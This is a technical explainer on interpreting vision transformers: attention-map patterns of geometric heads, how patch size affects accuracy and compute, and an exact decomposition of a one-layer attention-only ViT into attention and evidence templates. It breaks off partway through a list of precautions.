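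A slightly different head might make every patch attend to the leftmost grid column, whatever its own position. Every row of the map would then be bright at tokens 1, 8, 15, 22, 29, 36 and 43, forming vertical stripes that are still seven tokens apart.

The same reasoning gives the shapes for other simple heads:

| What each patch attends to | What the 50 × 50 map looks like |
|---|---|
| Itself | The main diagonal |
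| The patch below | One diagonal, seven cells to the right of the main one |
| The patch to its right | One diagonal, one cell to the right, with a gap in every seventh row |
| All patches in its grid row | Bright squares, seven cells wide, along the main diagonal |
| One particular patch | One vertical stripe |

The gaps appear because tokens 7, 14, 21 and so on lie at the right-hand edge of the photograph and have no patch to their right. The map is easy to misread here because tokens 7 and 8 are neighbours on the axis but lie at opposite sides of the image. On a 14 × 14 grid, every 7 in these rules becomes 14.

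In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined a trained 12-layer ViT with 32-pixel patches. Counting layers from 0, they found four heads in layers 1 and 2 that link patches to their neighbours to the left, right, above and below. In layers 3 and 4, they found heads that attend along a whole row or column of the grid.

Li and colleagues found similar heads in a patch-16 model. In one of them, each patch attends to the patch beneath it, except in the bottom row, where patches attend to the CLS token instead. This head's attention map has a diagonal 14 cells from the main one and a short bright segment in the CLS column.

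A single map cannot show whether a head responds to position or to the photograph's content. Li and colleagues sorted the patch-to-patch maps of their ViT into 13 patterns, built from diagonals, horizontal lines, vertical lines and blocks. Diagonals and horizontal lines usually stayed the same across images. Vertical lines and blocks moved with the content, for example when many patches attended to a cat's face. Comparing maps from a few other photographs can therefore test whether a vertical stripe means that the head attends to a fixed place.

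### Corner, edges and modulus heads

Besides the corner head and the edges head, Joseph found a third geometric head in the first layer and named it the modulus head. The name presumably refers to the remainder in the formula above, which gives a patch's grid column.

These heads probably come from an ordinary 12-layer ViT with 32-pixel patches, not from a toy. Joseph does not name the model, and its 50 × 50 maps fit both an ordinary patch-32 ViT and the three-layer toy. But the activation-patching example in the same post uses a head in layer 11, which a three-layer model does not have. Joseph might have used different models for the two demonstrations. It is easy to check whether the toy has a corner head.

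The first layer's geometric heads are unsurprising because each token enters that layer with its position embedding already added. Part of every attention score therefore depends on position alone and is the same for every photograph. The position embeddings already have a striped structure. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) plots the dot product of every pair of position embeddings in a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. The plot has a bright main diagonal and further diagonals at regular intervals, much like the map of a head that attends along grid columns. A head will also produce stripes if its QK circuit, the matrix that determines where it attends, preserves some of this similarity.

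The meaning of these heads' names also depends on patch size. On a 7 × 7 grid, 24 of the 49 patches touch the border, so a head that picks out the border patches covers almost half the image. On a 14 × 14 grid, it covers 52 of 196 patches, or about a quarter. An "edges head" in a patch-32 model may therefore behave differently from one in a patch-16 model.

### Scores and patterns

Joseph saw the three geometric heads in the attention scores, before the softmax, and remarks that scores sometimes look easier to interpret than attention patterns. Joseph lists how to connect the two as an open problem.

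The softmax is part of the reason, because it exaggerates differences between scores. For example, a patch might give the CLS token a score of 6, the seven patches in its own grid column a score of 3 each, and the other 42 patches a score of 0. After the softmax, the CLS token has a weight of 0.69, each patch in the column has 0.034, and each remaining patch has 0.002. On a plot of the scores, the column is halfway between the darkest and the brightest cell. On a plot of the attention pattern, it is one twentieth as bright as the CLS cell and almost disappears, yet the seven patches together receive 24% of the attention.

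Scores can mislead in the opposite direction. Yeh and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all of one query's scores leaves its pattern unchanged. A map row that is bright from end to end may therefore have no effect on where the token attends. The logarithm of the pattern makes the relationship exact. If $s_{ij}$ is the score from token $i$ to token $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight after the softmax, then

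$$\log A_{ij} = s_{ij} - \log \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$$

The last term is the same for the whole row, so plotting the pattern on a logarithmic scale keeps the visible structure of the scores and removes the part that doesn't affect the softmax. Subtracting each row's average from the scores has nearly the same effect.

If the corners are bright as keys, the corner head's score map has vertical stripes at tokens 1, 7, 43 and 49, and other patches do attend more to the corners. If they are bright as queries, the stripes are horizontal and might vanish in the attention pattern. A geometric shape in the scores is a good reason to look further at a head, but the attention pattern determines how the head mixes information across tokens.

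### Inspecting larger maps

Even with software that can draw a 197 × 197 map, few people would want to read 38,809 cells one by one. Several summaries reduce the amount to look at, and most of them grow much more slowly than the full map:

| View of one head, for one image | Patch size 32 | Patch size 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Full map | 2,500 weights | 38,809 weights |
| CLS row | 50 weights | 197 weights |
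| Average by relative position | 169 numbers | 729 numbers |
| Average by number of steps | 7 numbers | 14 numbers |
| Mean attention distance | 1 number | 1 number |
| Joint query-key plot | 100 points | 394 points |

The CLS row is the natural place to start because in the last layer no other row can affect the class scores. The four CLS rows of the one-layer attention-only toy contain 788 weights in total, less than a third of the number in one full patch-32 map. A researcher can arrange each row's 196 patch weights in a 14 × 14 grid and lay it over the photograph. When Li and colleagues did this for a last-layer head and a photograph of a macaw, the bright patches fell on the blue of the bird's wings.

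In a deeper model, the CLS row does not show how patches attend to each other in earlier layers. Li and colleagues tested this by setting parts of a head's attention map to zero. For the same macaw image, removing one first-layer head pushed the correct class out of the model's top five guesses, but removing only that head's weights to and from the CLS token made little difference. The head was important because of its patch-to-patch weights, which made each patch attend strongly to itself.

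Another option is to look at one query at a time. In the viewer that Yeh and colleagues built, the user clicks on a patch to see how much attention it pays to every part of the photograph. This works for any patch in any layer, but a single query doesn't show the general rule a head follows. If a patch attends to its own grid column and a lamp post stands there, the user can't tell which of the two the head is following. Checking every query is slow, since a three-layer patch-16 toy has 2,364 such pictures for each image. The viewer can also draw an arrow from each patch to the patch it attends to most, which covers the whole image but leaves out the weaker links. Yeh and colleagues tried drawing every link and found the result too crowded to read.

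Averaging by relative position reveals rules of this kind. For every displacement, such as "one row down and two columns right", a researcher averages the attention weight over all pairs of patches separated by it. In the resulting map, a head that attends to the patch below has one bright cell, and a head that attends along grid columns has a vertical line. The average hides anything tied to a fixed place or a particular object. For example, a head that attends to the corners becomes a blur, because the corners lie in a different direction from each patch. The longest displacements are also unreliable, since only one pair of patches in a 14 × 14 grid is separated by 13 rows down and 13 columns right.

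Li and colleagues use a shorter version that averages over all patches the same number of steps away, counting diagonal steps. It separates heads that attend nearby from those that attend across the image, but it discards direction, so a head attending to the patch above looks the same as one attending to the patch below.

Mean attention distance reduces the head to one number. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance in pixels between patches $i$ and $j$, and $N$ is the number of patches, it is

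$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

The measure is most useful for comparing many heads or several models. Gosthipaty and Paul calculated it over 1,000 ImageNet images and found that heads attended over longer distances in a ViT pretrained on a larger dataset. They also found that heads attended over shorter distances in a ViT trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, an image model that works mainly with nearby pixels.

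But very different heads can have the same mean distance. A head that always attends to the patch 32 pixels to the right has a mean distance of 32 pixels, and so does a head that divides its attention equally between the patch itself and another patch 64 pixels away. Gosthipaty and Paul's code also drops the CLS token without rescaling the remaining weights, so a head whose patches attend mostly to the CLS token appears to attend to nearby patches. It helps to check how much attention goes to the CLS token before using the measure on a toy model.

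Yeh and colleagues introduced joint query-key plots, which replace the attention map with two points per token, one for its query and one for its key, arranged so that a query lies close to the keys it attends to. The number of points grows in proportion to the number of tokens, not its square, so one plot can combine several images. Larger patches still help, since the viewer shows ten images per head for a patch-32 ViT but only four for a patch-16 ViT. These plots revealed one head that arranges patches by brightness and another that arranges them by hue, which would be hard to notice in a map whose axes follow position.

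However, distances on the plot are only approximate, because each query and key in these ViTs is a list of 64 numbers and a flat plot cannot preserve all the distances between them. One researcher whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The distortion may be greater for toy models, because the only one with published settings has 192 numbers per head. A plot that combines images also puts patches from different photographs side by side, although they can never attend to each other.

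When a model has many heads, it helps to calculate a few measures for all of them before opening any attention maps. Anthropic's *headvis*, a viewer for language models, includes measures such as how strongly a head attends to the previous token. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses a similar score to find induction heads. An equivalent for ViTs could be the share of attention that patches give to their own grid column. A head that spread its attention evenly over all 197 tokens would score about 7%, so a head that scored 60% would be worth inspecting. However, this approach finds only the kinds of head that somebody has already thought to measure.

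### What 32-pixel patches hide

Larger patches make the attention map easier to read by dividing the image more coarsely. If a goldfinch's eye and beak both fall within one 32-pixel patch, they share one token. A head can give that token a high weight, but it cannot attend to the beak and ignore the eye. The map therefore can't show which of the two led to the high weight, even with better visualization software.

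The loss is greatest for small objects. A bird 60 pixels long spans two or three 32-pixel patches, but four or five 16-pixel patches. In the patch-16 model, one attention head might link the bird's head to its wing and another the wing to the tail. In the patch-32 model, much of this linking has to happen inside the patch embedding, where attention maps can't show it. The patch-32 model is also less accurate than the patch-16 model of the same depth.

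The summaries in the previous table hide details that a researcher can still recover from the full attention map. A patch-32 model, however, never computes separate attention to an eye and a beak, so a researcher can't recover it.

### The missing attention-only model

Prisma's viewer cannot show the heads of its attention-only ImageNet models, which are the easiest to analyse mathematically, because none of them uses 32-pixel patches. It can show the heads of the patch-32 model, but that model also has MLP layers that transform the heads' outputs, and an attention map doesn't show that transformation.

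An attention-only model with three layers and 32-pixel patches would fill the gap. It would have about 10.3 million parameters at a width of 768. Researchers could train it with Prisma's code for custom toy models, then compare it head by head with the existing patch-32 model in the same viewer.

Merging tokens after the model has run can also make the existing attention-only models' patterns small enough to inspect. Each 2 × 2 square of 16-pixel patches covers the same area as one 32-pixel patch. Summing the weights over the four keys in a square and averaging over the four queries turns a 197 × 197 pattern into a 50 × 50 one whose rows still add up to 1. The merged map hides attention between patches in the same square. For example, a head that always attends to the patch on the right would appear to put about half its attention on the query's own square. But the full weights can still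 be checked, and the four CLS rows of the one-layer model are short enough to read without merging.

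## How patch size changes accuracy, compute and the content of a token

Larger patches make attention maps small enough to read, but they seem to lower accuracy. In Joseph's table, the three-layer full toy model classifies 28% of images correctly with 16-pixel patches and about 21.5% with 32-pixel patches.

Patch size may not be the only reason for the 6.5-point gap, because different people trained the two models, possibly with different recipes. In tests by Beyer and colleagues, recipe changes alone moved ViT-Small's accuracy by almost 13 points, so the gap is weak evidence about patch size. Experiments that change the patch size and keep the recipe fixed are more informative.

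### Accuracy from 16-pixel patches down to single pixels

In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained ImageNet-1k classifiers with patches 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 pixels wide. They used two 12-layer architectures. DeiT-Base is an ordinary ViT with the same shape as ViT-Base. Adventurer-Base replaces attention with Mamba, a layer that processes tokens in sequence, so its compute grows linearly with the number of tokens. They kept each architecture's training recipe the same for every patch size. To limit the ViT's compute, they gave it at most 4,096 tokens, which meant using smaller images for the smallest patches.

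| Model | Image size | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | 64 | 68.2% | 76.9% | 80.1% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| DeiT-Base | 128 | 78.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | – |
| DeiT-Base | 224 | 81.8% | 83.5% | – | – | – |
| Adventurer-Base | 224 | 82.6% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

Accuracy rose every time the patches shrank, but the gains quickly became smaller. Adventurer-Base improved by 1.3 points when patches went from 16 pixels to 8, and by 0.1 when they went from 2 pixels to 1. It reached the highest accuracy, 84.6%, with each pixel of a 224×224 image as a token, or 50,176 tokens in all. Adventurer-Base is not a ViT, so this result doesn't show how a ViT would perform with that many tokens.

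A later experiment took a ViT down to 2-pixel patches on full-size images. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) reports results for a 12-layer ViT of width 384, trained for 800 epochs at each patch size:

| Patch size | Patches | Top-1 | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 81.8% | 9.4 |
| 8 | 784 | 84.3% | 45.5 |
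| 4 | 3,136 | 85.1% | 317 |
| 2 | 12,544 | 85.3% | 3,444 |

The first halving of patch size raised accuracy by 2.5 points with about five times the compute, and the last raised it by 0.2 points with about eleven times. In the same experiment, a model that uses image-wide convolutions instead of attention stopped improving earlier, reaching 84.0% at both 4 and 2 pixels, so the benefit of small patches depends partly on how a model mixes its tokens.

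These experiments include no classifier with patches larger than 16 pixels, but Wang and colleagues did test larger patches in object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them. Adventurer-Base's average precision, the usual score for this task, rose from 44.1 with 64-pixel patches to 46.4 with 32-pixel patches and 48.4 with 16-pixel patches. So the trend continues in the range of patch sizes that matters for the Prisma models, at least for a task that depends heavily on fine position.

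### Exceptions to the trend

Reducing patch size doesn't always improve accuracy outside the benchmarks used by Wang and colleagues, who write that it "reliably guarantees performance gains". *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) reports results on medical images for models pretrained on other data. In one test on images 224 pixels wide, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) rose from 50% with a single patch covering the whole image to 76% with 56-pixel patches. It stayed between 75.5% and 77.2% for all patch sizes from 56 down to 7 pixels, peaked at 77.8% with 4-pixel patches, and fell with 2-pixel and 1-pixel patches. In that test, choosing 16-pixel patches over 32-pixel ones would have made little difference to accuracy.

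The best patch size also varied between architectures. On the study's smaller images, ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small did best with 2-pixel patches. FlexiViT, a 2022 design that trains one set of weights to work with many patch sizes, did best with 4-pixel patches.

*Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) reports a more drastic failure. It trained ViTs to predict how easily fluid flows through a material from a black-and-white image of its pores. The models learned with 16×16-pixel patches but failed to learn at all with 8×8 ones. The suggested reason is that an 8×8 patch of black or white pixels contains only 64 bits, which is too little information for a useful token. A colour patch of the same size contains 192 values with 256 levels each.

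The most relevant exception for toy models is a copying task in *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions*, because the attention model has only four blocks and 1.9 million parameters. It receives a mostly empty 64 by 64 image with one small handwritten digit and must reproduce the digit in a corner. These are its mean squared errors:

| Patch size | Error |
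|---|---|
| 1 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.0043 |
| 8 | 0.00026 |
| 16 | 0.00020 |

Larger patches helped a great deal here. Attention compares tokens, and a single pixel contains very little information to compare. The 12-layer ImageNet classifiers may avoid this problem because their early layers can combine neighbouring pixels into more distinctive features for later layers to use. A model with three or four layers has fewer layers in which to do this.

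Copying a digit is very different from classifying photographs, and an 8×8-pixel colour patch contains much more information than a single pixel. Even so, a three-layer ImageNet toy model may not gain as much from 8×8 patches as DeiT-Base did, and someone would have to train one to find out.

### Compute per layer

The cost of smaller patches is easier to predict. Suppose a block receives $N$ tokens of width $d$. Its four attention matrices have $d^2$ entries each, so applying them to every token takes $4Nd^2$ multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition). The MLP layer expands each token to $4d$ numbers and shrinks it again, for another $8Nd^2$. Comparing every query with every key takes $N^2d$ across all the heads, and so does adding up the weighted value vectors. The total is

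$$12Nd^2 + 2N^2d$$

The number of heads doesn't appear because the heads divide the width between them. The softmax, GELU and normalisation add comparatively little.

The next table applies the formula to 224-pixel images and a width of 768, counting the CLS token. The last column gives Wang and colleagues' estimates of DeiT-Base's training time per pass through ImageNet, in hours on one A100 graphics processor.

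| Patch size | Tokens | Multiply-adds per layer (billions) | Share from the $N^2$ term | Hours per epoch, DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50 | 0.36 | 1% | – |
| 16 | 197 | 1.45 | 4% | 0.36 |
| 8 | 785 | 6.50 | 15% | 1.86 |
| 4 | 3,137 | 37.3 | 41% | 9.79 |
| 2 | 12,545 | 331 | 73% | 80.1 |
| 1 | 50,177 | 4,222 | 92% | 968 |

Reducing the patch size from 32 to 16 pixels increases compute about fourfold, almost exactly in proportion to the number of tokens. The quadratic term exceeds the linear one only when $N$ is greater than $6d$, or 4,608 tokens at this width. The formula also matches the operation counts for the ViT of width 384 to within about 4%, if each multiply-add counts as two operations.

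The bottom row shows why Wang and colleagues switched to Mamba. At 968 hours per epoch, training a pixel-level ViT for 300 epochs would take about 290,000 hours of processor time, while their whole study used about 50,000. Adventurer-Base, a Mamba model, needs 115 hours per epoch with the same tokens.

An attention-only model has no MLP layer, so the formula becomes $4Nd^2 + 2N^2d$. The quadratic term then makes up 11% of the arithmetic at 197 tokens and overtakes the linear term at 1,536. A patch-16 attention-only model still needs only 4.3 times as much arithmetic per layer as a patch-32 one. The patch embedding takes the same amount of arithmetic at both patch sizes, because the model multiplies every pixel value by 768 weights either way.

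For toy models, training compute is a poor reason to choose 32-pixel patches. Quadratic growth becomes a problem much sooner when researchers store or display attention maps, since halving the patch width makes each map almost 16 times larger. Ordinary training can avoid storing the maps. Wang and colleagues used FlashAttention, which calculates attention in small pieces and discards each piece after use. Their memory use rose only from 62 to 252 MB per image when they went from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches. Researchers who need the whole map can't save memory this way.

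### The patch embedding as compression

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains from smaller patches to information that larger patches lose. How much a model must lose depends on how many values the patch has ($3P^2$ for a colour patch of side $P$) and how many its token has ($d$).

A 16-pixel RGB patch has 768 values (16 × 16 × 3), so a model with a width of 768 has a square embedding matrix. If the matrix is invertible, a researcher can recover the patch's exact pixels from the token entering the first layer by subtracting the position embedding and the bias, then multiplying by the inverse matrix. Training doesn't guarantee a matrix that is easy to invert, but researchers can check the Prisma models by calculating the singular values of their embedding matrices.

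A 32-pixel patch has 3,072 values, four times as many as its 768-dimensional token. Whatever the weights are, at least 2,304 independent changes to the pixels leave the token the same. No later layer can respond to those changes, and no interpretability method can find them in the model's activations.

For photographs, this loss is milder than it sounds because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If the matrix averaged each 2 by 2 square of pixels, the 3,072 values would become 768, and the model would in effect receive the photograph at 112 by 112 pixels, divided into 16-pixel patches. Training can find a better summary than averaging, so a patch-32 model should be able to do roughly as well as a patch-16 model of the same width on half-size images.

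DeiT-Base on 128-pixel images comes close to that case. With 16-pixel patches, it reached 78.1% accuracy, 3.7 points below its result on 224-pixel images. The gap between the two Prisma models is larger, at about 6.5 points. Either shallow models lose more accuracy from coarse patches, or part of the gap comes from the different training recipes. The comparison is too rough to decide between these explanations, but it suggests that patch size could account for more than half of the gap.

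However, lost pixels can't fully explain the gains from patches smaller than 16 pixels. DeiT-Base has a width of 768, which is enough to hold all 768 values of a 16-pixel RGB patch, yet 8-pixel patches raised its accuracy from 81.8% to 83.5%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether smaller patches help because they carry finer information or because they produce more tokens. They kept 16-pixel patches on 128-pixel images and created extra tokens by interpolating between the existing ones. Going from 64 to 1,024 tokens raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, to 78.2%. Real 4-pixel patches, which also give 1,024 tokens, reached 82.3%, so the number of tokens alone doesn't explain the gain.

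But interpolated tokens are blends of whole patches, so the control doesn't give the model separate tokens for separate small regions either. Large patches may therefore preserve the information, but in a form that is hard to use. If a bird's eye and beak share a 16-pixel token, later layers have to separate the two from a single vector, even if it preserves every pixel. With smaller patches, the eye and beak are already in separate tokens.

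The width of the token offers another way to test the compression account, since narrow models should gain most from smaller patches. Wang and colleagues trained three widths of Adventurer on 224-pixel images:

| Width | Accuracy with 16-pixel patches | Accuracy with 8-pixel patches | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 78.2% | 80.9% | 2.7 |
| 512 | 81.8% | 83.0% | 1.2 |
| 768 | 82.6% | 83.9% | 1.3 |

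The narrowest model gained the most, but it also had the most room to improve. The models of width 512 and 768 gained about the same amount, although only the model of width 512 has to compress a 16-pixel patch.

Ligensa, Pauls and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing*, found better support for compression. They predicted tree height from satellite images, varying patch size and token width independently and training each combination five times. Smaller patches gave better predictions at any given width, and the advantage shrank as the tokens became wider. The best width was 96 for single-pixel patches and 192 for patches of 2, 4 or 8 pixels. They reason that a token covering less of the image has less to store. Even so, the best single-pixel model used tokens eight times wider than their input, because each pixel has only 12 values.

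Tokens need that extra width because they also have to store the outputs of later layers. If the pixels of a 16-pixel patch occupy all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, those outputs must overlap with them. Discarding some pixel detail at the start can therefore help a model classify images, even where the embedding could preserve all of it.

### Active features per patch

A token that covers more of the image may also be harder to break down into features. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They used the B/32 version, which has the width and depth of ViT-Base and 32-pixel patches. A typical patch token had 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in the language model GPT-2. They put the difference at 3 to 14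 times, although the ratio between those ranges is at least six.

This matters in practice because few people would read a list of 500 features for each of 49 patches.

Patch size could be part of the reason. A text token is usually a word or a piece of one, whereas a 32-pixel patch might include an eye, a beak and some of the branch behind them. It covers the same area as four 16-pixel patches, so 500 active features correspond to 125 per 16-pixel area:

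$$\frac{500}{(32/16)^2} = 125$$

Dividing the full range of 300 to 700 active features by four gives 75 to 175, which is still well above the figure for GPT-2. Dividing by four probably overstates the effect of patch size, because a feature that is active across the whole patch, such as one for feathers, counts once in a 32-pixel token but would count once in each of four 16-pixel tokens. A 16-pixel token would then have more than 125 active features, and patch size would explain less than a factor of four.

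Other results from Joseph and colleagues suggest that the number of active features increases with the amount of content in a token. Patches near the centre of the image, where photographers tend to place their subject, have more active features than patches near the border, although all are the same size. The CLS token has few active features in the early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7, presumably because it has gathered information from the patches by then.

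The number of active features also depends on how researchers train the SAE. One common method penalizes active features, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer of them but makes the reconstruction of the token less accurate. Another method fixes the average number in advance. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) sets it to 32 for two large ViTs with 16-pixel patches, using a dictionary of 16,384 features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses 32, with a dictionary of 6,144, for DINOv2, a ViT with 14-pixel patches. Because the researchers chose 32 before training, the difference between 500 and 32 is not evidence that smaller patches lead to fewer active features.

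A proper test would compare SAEs on two models that differ only in patch size, using the same training images and dictionary size, and count the active features needed for equally accurate reconstructions. There does not seem to be a published comparison like this. CLIP would be a convenient starting point because OpenAI released its base-sized ViT with both 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches. The two three-layer Prisma models would take less compute, but any difference between them could again come from their training recipes.

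## How an attention-only vision transformer can be written out exactly

Attention-only models are considered easier to analyse mathematically than models with MLP layers because they have fewer nonlinear operations. If they also lack layer normalisation, as Vadi's patch-16 models do, the only nonlinear operation is the softmax inside each attention head. Every other step adds vectors or multiplies them by a fixed matrix, and a series of these steps can be combined into a single matrix. In a one-layer model, the combined matrices are small enough to display as pictures, and a researcher can recompute the model's answer from them.

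### The two matrices that describe a head

Each of the one-layer toy's four heads has four weight matrices. $\mathbf{W}_Q$, $\mathbf{W}_K$ and $\mathbf{W}_V$ turn a token's 768 numbers into a query, a key and a value of 192 numbers each, and $\mathbf{W}_O$ turns the result back into 768. Elhage and colleagues showed that these matrices affect the model's output only through two products:

$$\mathbf{W}_{QK} = \mathbf{W}_Q^\top \mathbf{W}_K, \qquad \mathbf{W}_{OV} = \mathbf{W}_O \mathbf{W}_V$$

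Both products are 768 × 768. Leaving out biases, the attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ and the head's output at token $i$ are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{x}_i^\top \mathbf{W}_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_j}{\sqrt{192}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \mathbf{W}_{OV}\, \mathbf{x}_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight after the softmax. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes once it attends there.

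The products are more informative than the four separate matrices. Doubling every entry of $\mathbf{W}_Q$ and halving every entry of $\mathbf{W}_K$ changes the queries and keys but leaves the scores unchanged, so a single entry of a query can't be interpreted on its own.

Each product also has a rank of at most 192, because everything passes through a vector of 192 numbers. At least 576 of the 768 independent directions in a token's vector therefore have no effect on a given head's output. A ViT-Base head has vectors of only 64 numbers, so at least 704 directions have no effect on its output.

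### One layer: where each head attends

In a one-layer model, the CLS token enters the attention layer as $\mathbf{x}_0 = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{u}_0$ for every photograph. Each head's CLS query is therefore a constant vector $\mathbf{q} = \mathbf{W}_Q \mathbf{x}_0$, and no other query affects the class scores.

Patch $j$ enters as $\mathbf{x}_j = \mathbf{E}\mathbf{p}_j + \mathbf{u}_j$, where $\mathbf{p}_j$ is its list of 768 pixel values and $\mathbf{u}_j$ is its position embedding. Its score is then

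$$s_j = \frac{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{W}_K (\mathbf{E}\mathbf{p}_j + \mathbf{u}_j)}{\sqrt{192}} = \mathbf{t}^\top \mathbf{p}_j + m_j$$

with

$$\mathbf{t} = \frac{\mathbf{E}^\top \mathbf{W}_K^\top \mathbf{q}}{\sqrt{192}}, \qquad m_j = \frac{\mathbf{q}^\top \mathbf{W}_K \mathbf{u}_j}{\sqrt{192}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{t}$ is the head's attention template. It has one number for each colour value of each pixel in a patch, so a researcher can display it as a 16 × 16 colour image. The 196 values of $m_j$ form a 14 × 14 position map. To score a patch, the head multiplies each pixel value by the matching template value, adds up the products, and adds the map's value for the patch's position.

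A template with high values in the blue channel and low values in the other two would give blue patches high scores. One that is bright on the left and dark on the right would give high scores to patches with the same pattern. It would give low scores to patches that are dark on the left and bright on the right, because reversing the contrast reverses the sign of the match. Shifting fine stripes by half their period also turns a strong match into a strong mismatch, so a single head cannot give high scores to stripes in general.

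The softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{m_j}\, e^{\mathbf{t}^\top \mathbf{p}_j}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_{k=1}^{196} e^{m_k}\, e^{\mathbf{t}^\top \mathbf{p}_k}}$$

Here $s_0$, the CLS token's score for itself, is also a constant. The numerator is the product of two factors, one that depends on the patch's position and one that depends on its content.

One head's attention rule therefore takes 768 + 196 + 1 = 965 numbers, and the whole model's takes 3,860, compared with about 2.5 billion table entries for a single head of a one-layer language model. Patches have no vocabulary, but the rule doesn't need one because the template gives the score of any possible patch.

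### One layer: what each head adds to the class scores

The same substitution works for the OV circuit. Write $\mathbf{w}_k$ for the row of the classification head that belongs to class $k$. If a head gave all its attention to patch $j$, it would add this amount to the score for class $k$:

$$e_{kj} = \mathbf{w}_k^\top \mathbf{W}_{OV} (\mathbf{E}\mathbf{p}_j + \mathbf{u}_j) = \mathbf{v}_k^\top \mathbf{p}_j + n_{kj}$$

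The vector $\mathbf{v}_k = \mathbf{E}^\top \mathbf{W}_{OV}^\top \mathbf{w}_k$ is a second 16 × 16 colour template, which measures a patch's evidence for the class, and $n_{kj}$ is a second position map. Adding up the four heads gives the complete model:

$$\text{score}_k = b_k + \sum_{h=1}^{4} \sum_{j=0}^{196} A_j^h\, e_{kj}^h$$

Token 0 is the CLS token, whose evidence is constant because it contains no pixels. The constant $b_k$ combines the contributions of the original CLS vector and the biases. A bias on the keys shifts all of a head's scores equally, so the softmax cancels it. A bias on the values adds the same amount for every photograph because the attention weights sum to 1.

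The class scores are thus a constant plus a weighted sum of evidence from single patches, which makes the model a weighted bag of patches. A patch affects the others only by changing their share of the attention. If the position maps were flat, shuffling the photograph's 196 patches would leave every class score unchanged.

Each head has one attention template for all 1,000 classes, so a head that attends to yellow patches in a photograph of a goldfinch must also attend to them in one of a fire engine. Only the evidence templates differ between the two classes. The one-layer language models had the same limitation, which produced mistakes such as "keep in bay".

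### A worked example with three patches

Suppose that a very small model has one head and describes each patch with two numbers, for yellow and red. A photograph contains a yellow wing on the left, a red berry in the centre and grey sky on the right. The model has these parts:

- The attention template is (2, 1), so yellow counts twice as much as red.
- The position map adds 1 to the score of the centre patch and nothing to the others.
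- The goldfinch evidence template is (3, −1), and the fire engine evidence template is (−1, 4).
- The CLS token has a score of 0 and provides no evidence, and all other constants are 0.

| Token | Yellow, red | Score | Weight | Goldfinch evidence | Fire engine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing, left | 1, 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0.44 | 3 | −1 |
| Berry, centre | 0, 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.44 | −1 | 4 |
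| Sky, right | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| CLS | – | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The score for goldfinch is 0.44 × 3 − 0.44 × 1 = 0.88. The score for fire engine is −0.44 × 1 + 0.44 × 4 = 1.32, so the model gives the wrong answer.

Swapping the wing and the berry raises the wing's attention score to 3 and lowers the berry's to 1, which changes their weights to 0.81 and 0.11. Goldfinch now gets 2.32 and fire engine gets −0.37. The evidence from each patch is the same as before.

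Patches compete for attention, so replacing the sky with a second berry lowers the wing's weight from 0.81 to 0.76, although the wing itself has not changed. The wing still gets 7.4 times as much weight as the first berry, because the ratio between two patches' weights depends only on those two patches' scores.

### What a bag of patches can and cannot detect

A goldfinch has a yellow body and black wings. Two heads together can detect that both colours are present. Suppose the first head puts nearly all its attention on yellow patches and adds 1 to the goldfinch score if there are any, and the second does the same for black. If a photograph has no patches of a head's colour, that head puts its attention on the CLS token and adds nothing. The score is then 1 for a photograph with only one of the colours and 2 for a photograph with both.

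But the score is also 2 if the yellow and black patches are at opposite corners of the photograph. Position maps help only with fixed places, for example by giving more weight to black patches in the upper half. The formula never compares the positions of two patches, so no setting of the templates and maps can detect a yellow patch next to a black one wherever the pair appears.

### Reading the templates

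Four heads and 1,000 classes give 4,000 evidence templates, too many to look at one by one. But each head's templates form a 1,000 × 768 matrix with a rank of at most 192, so a singular value decomposition splits it into at most 192 pairs. Each pair consists of a colour template and a list of how much that template raises or lowers each class. Sorting the pairs by strength lets a researcher start with the few that matter most. Elhage and colleagues hoped a decomposition like this would summarise their much larger tables, but had not settled on one.

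"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" summarises copying, the most common behaviour in its one-layer models, by multiplying out the matrix that connects each input word to each output word and checking whether its eigenvalues are positive. Positive eigenvalues suggest that words raise their own probability. This test doesn't carry over to ViTs because their inputs are pixels and their outputs are classes, so the matrix isn't square and has no eigenvalues.

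Three precautions apply when reading a template:

- Adding the same template to all 1,000 classes changes no prediction, so it is better to display the difference between two classes, such as goldfinch minus fire engine.
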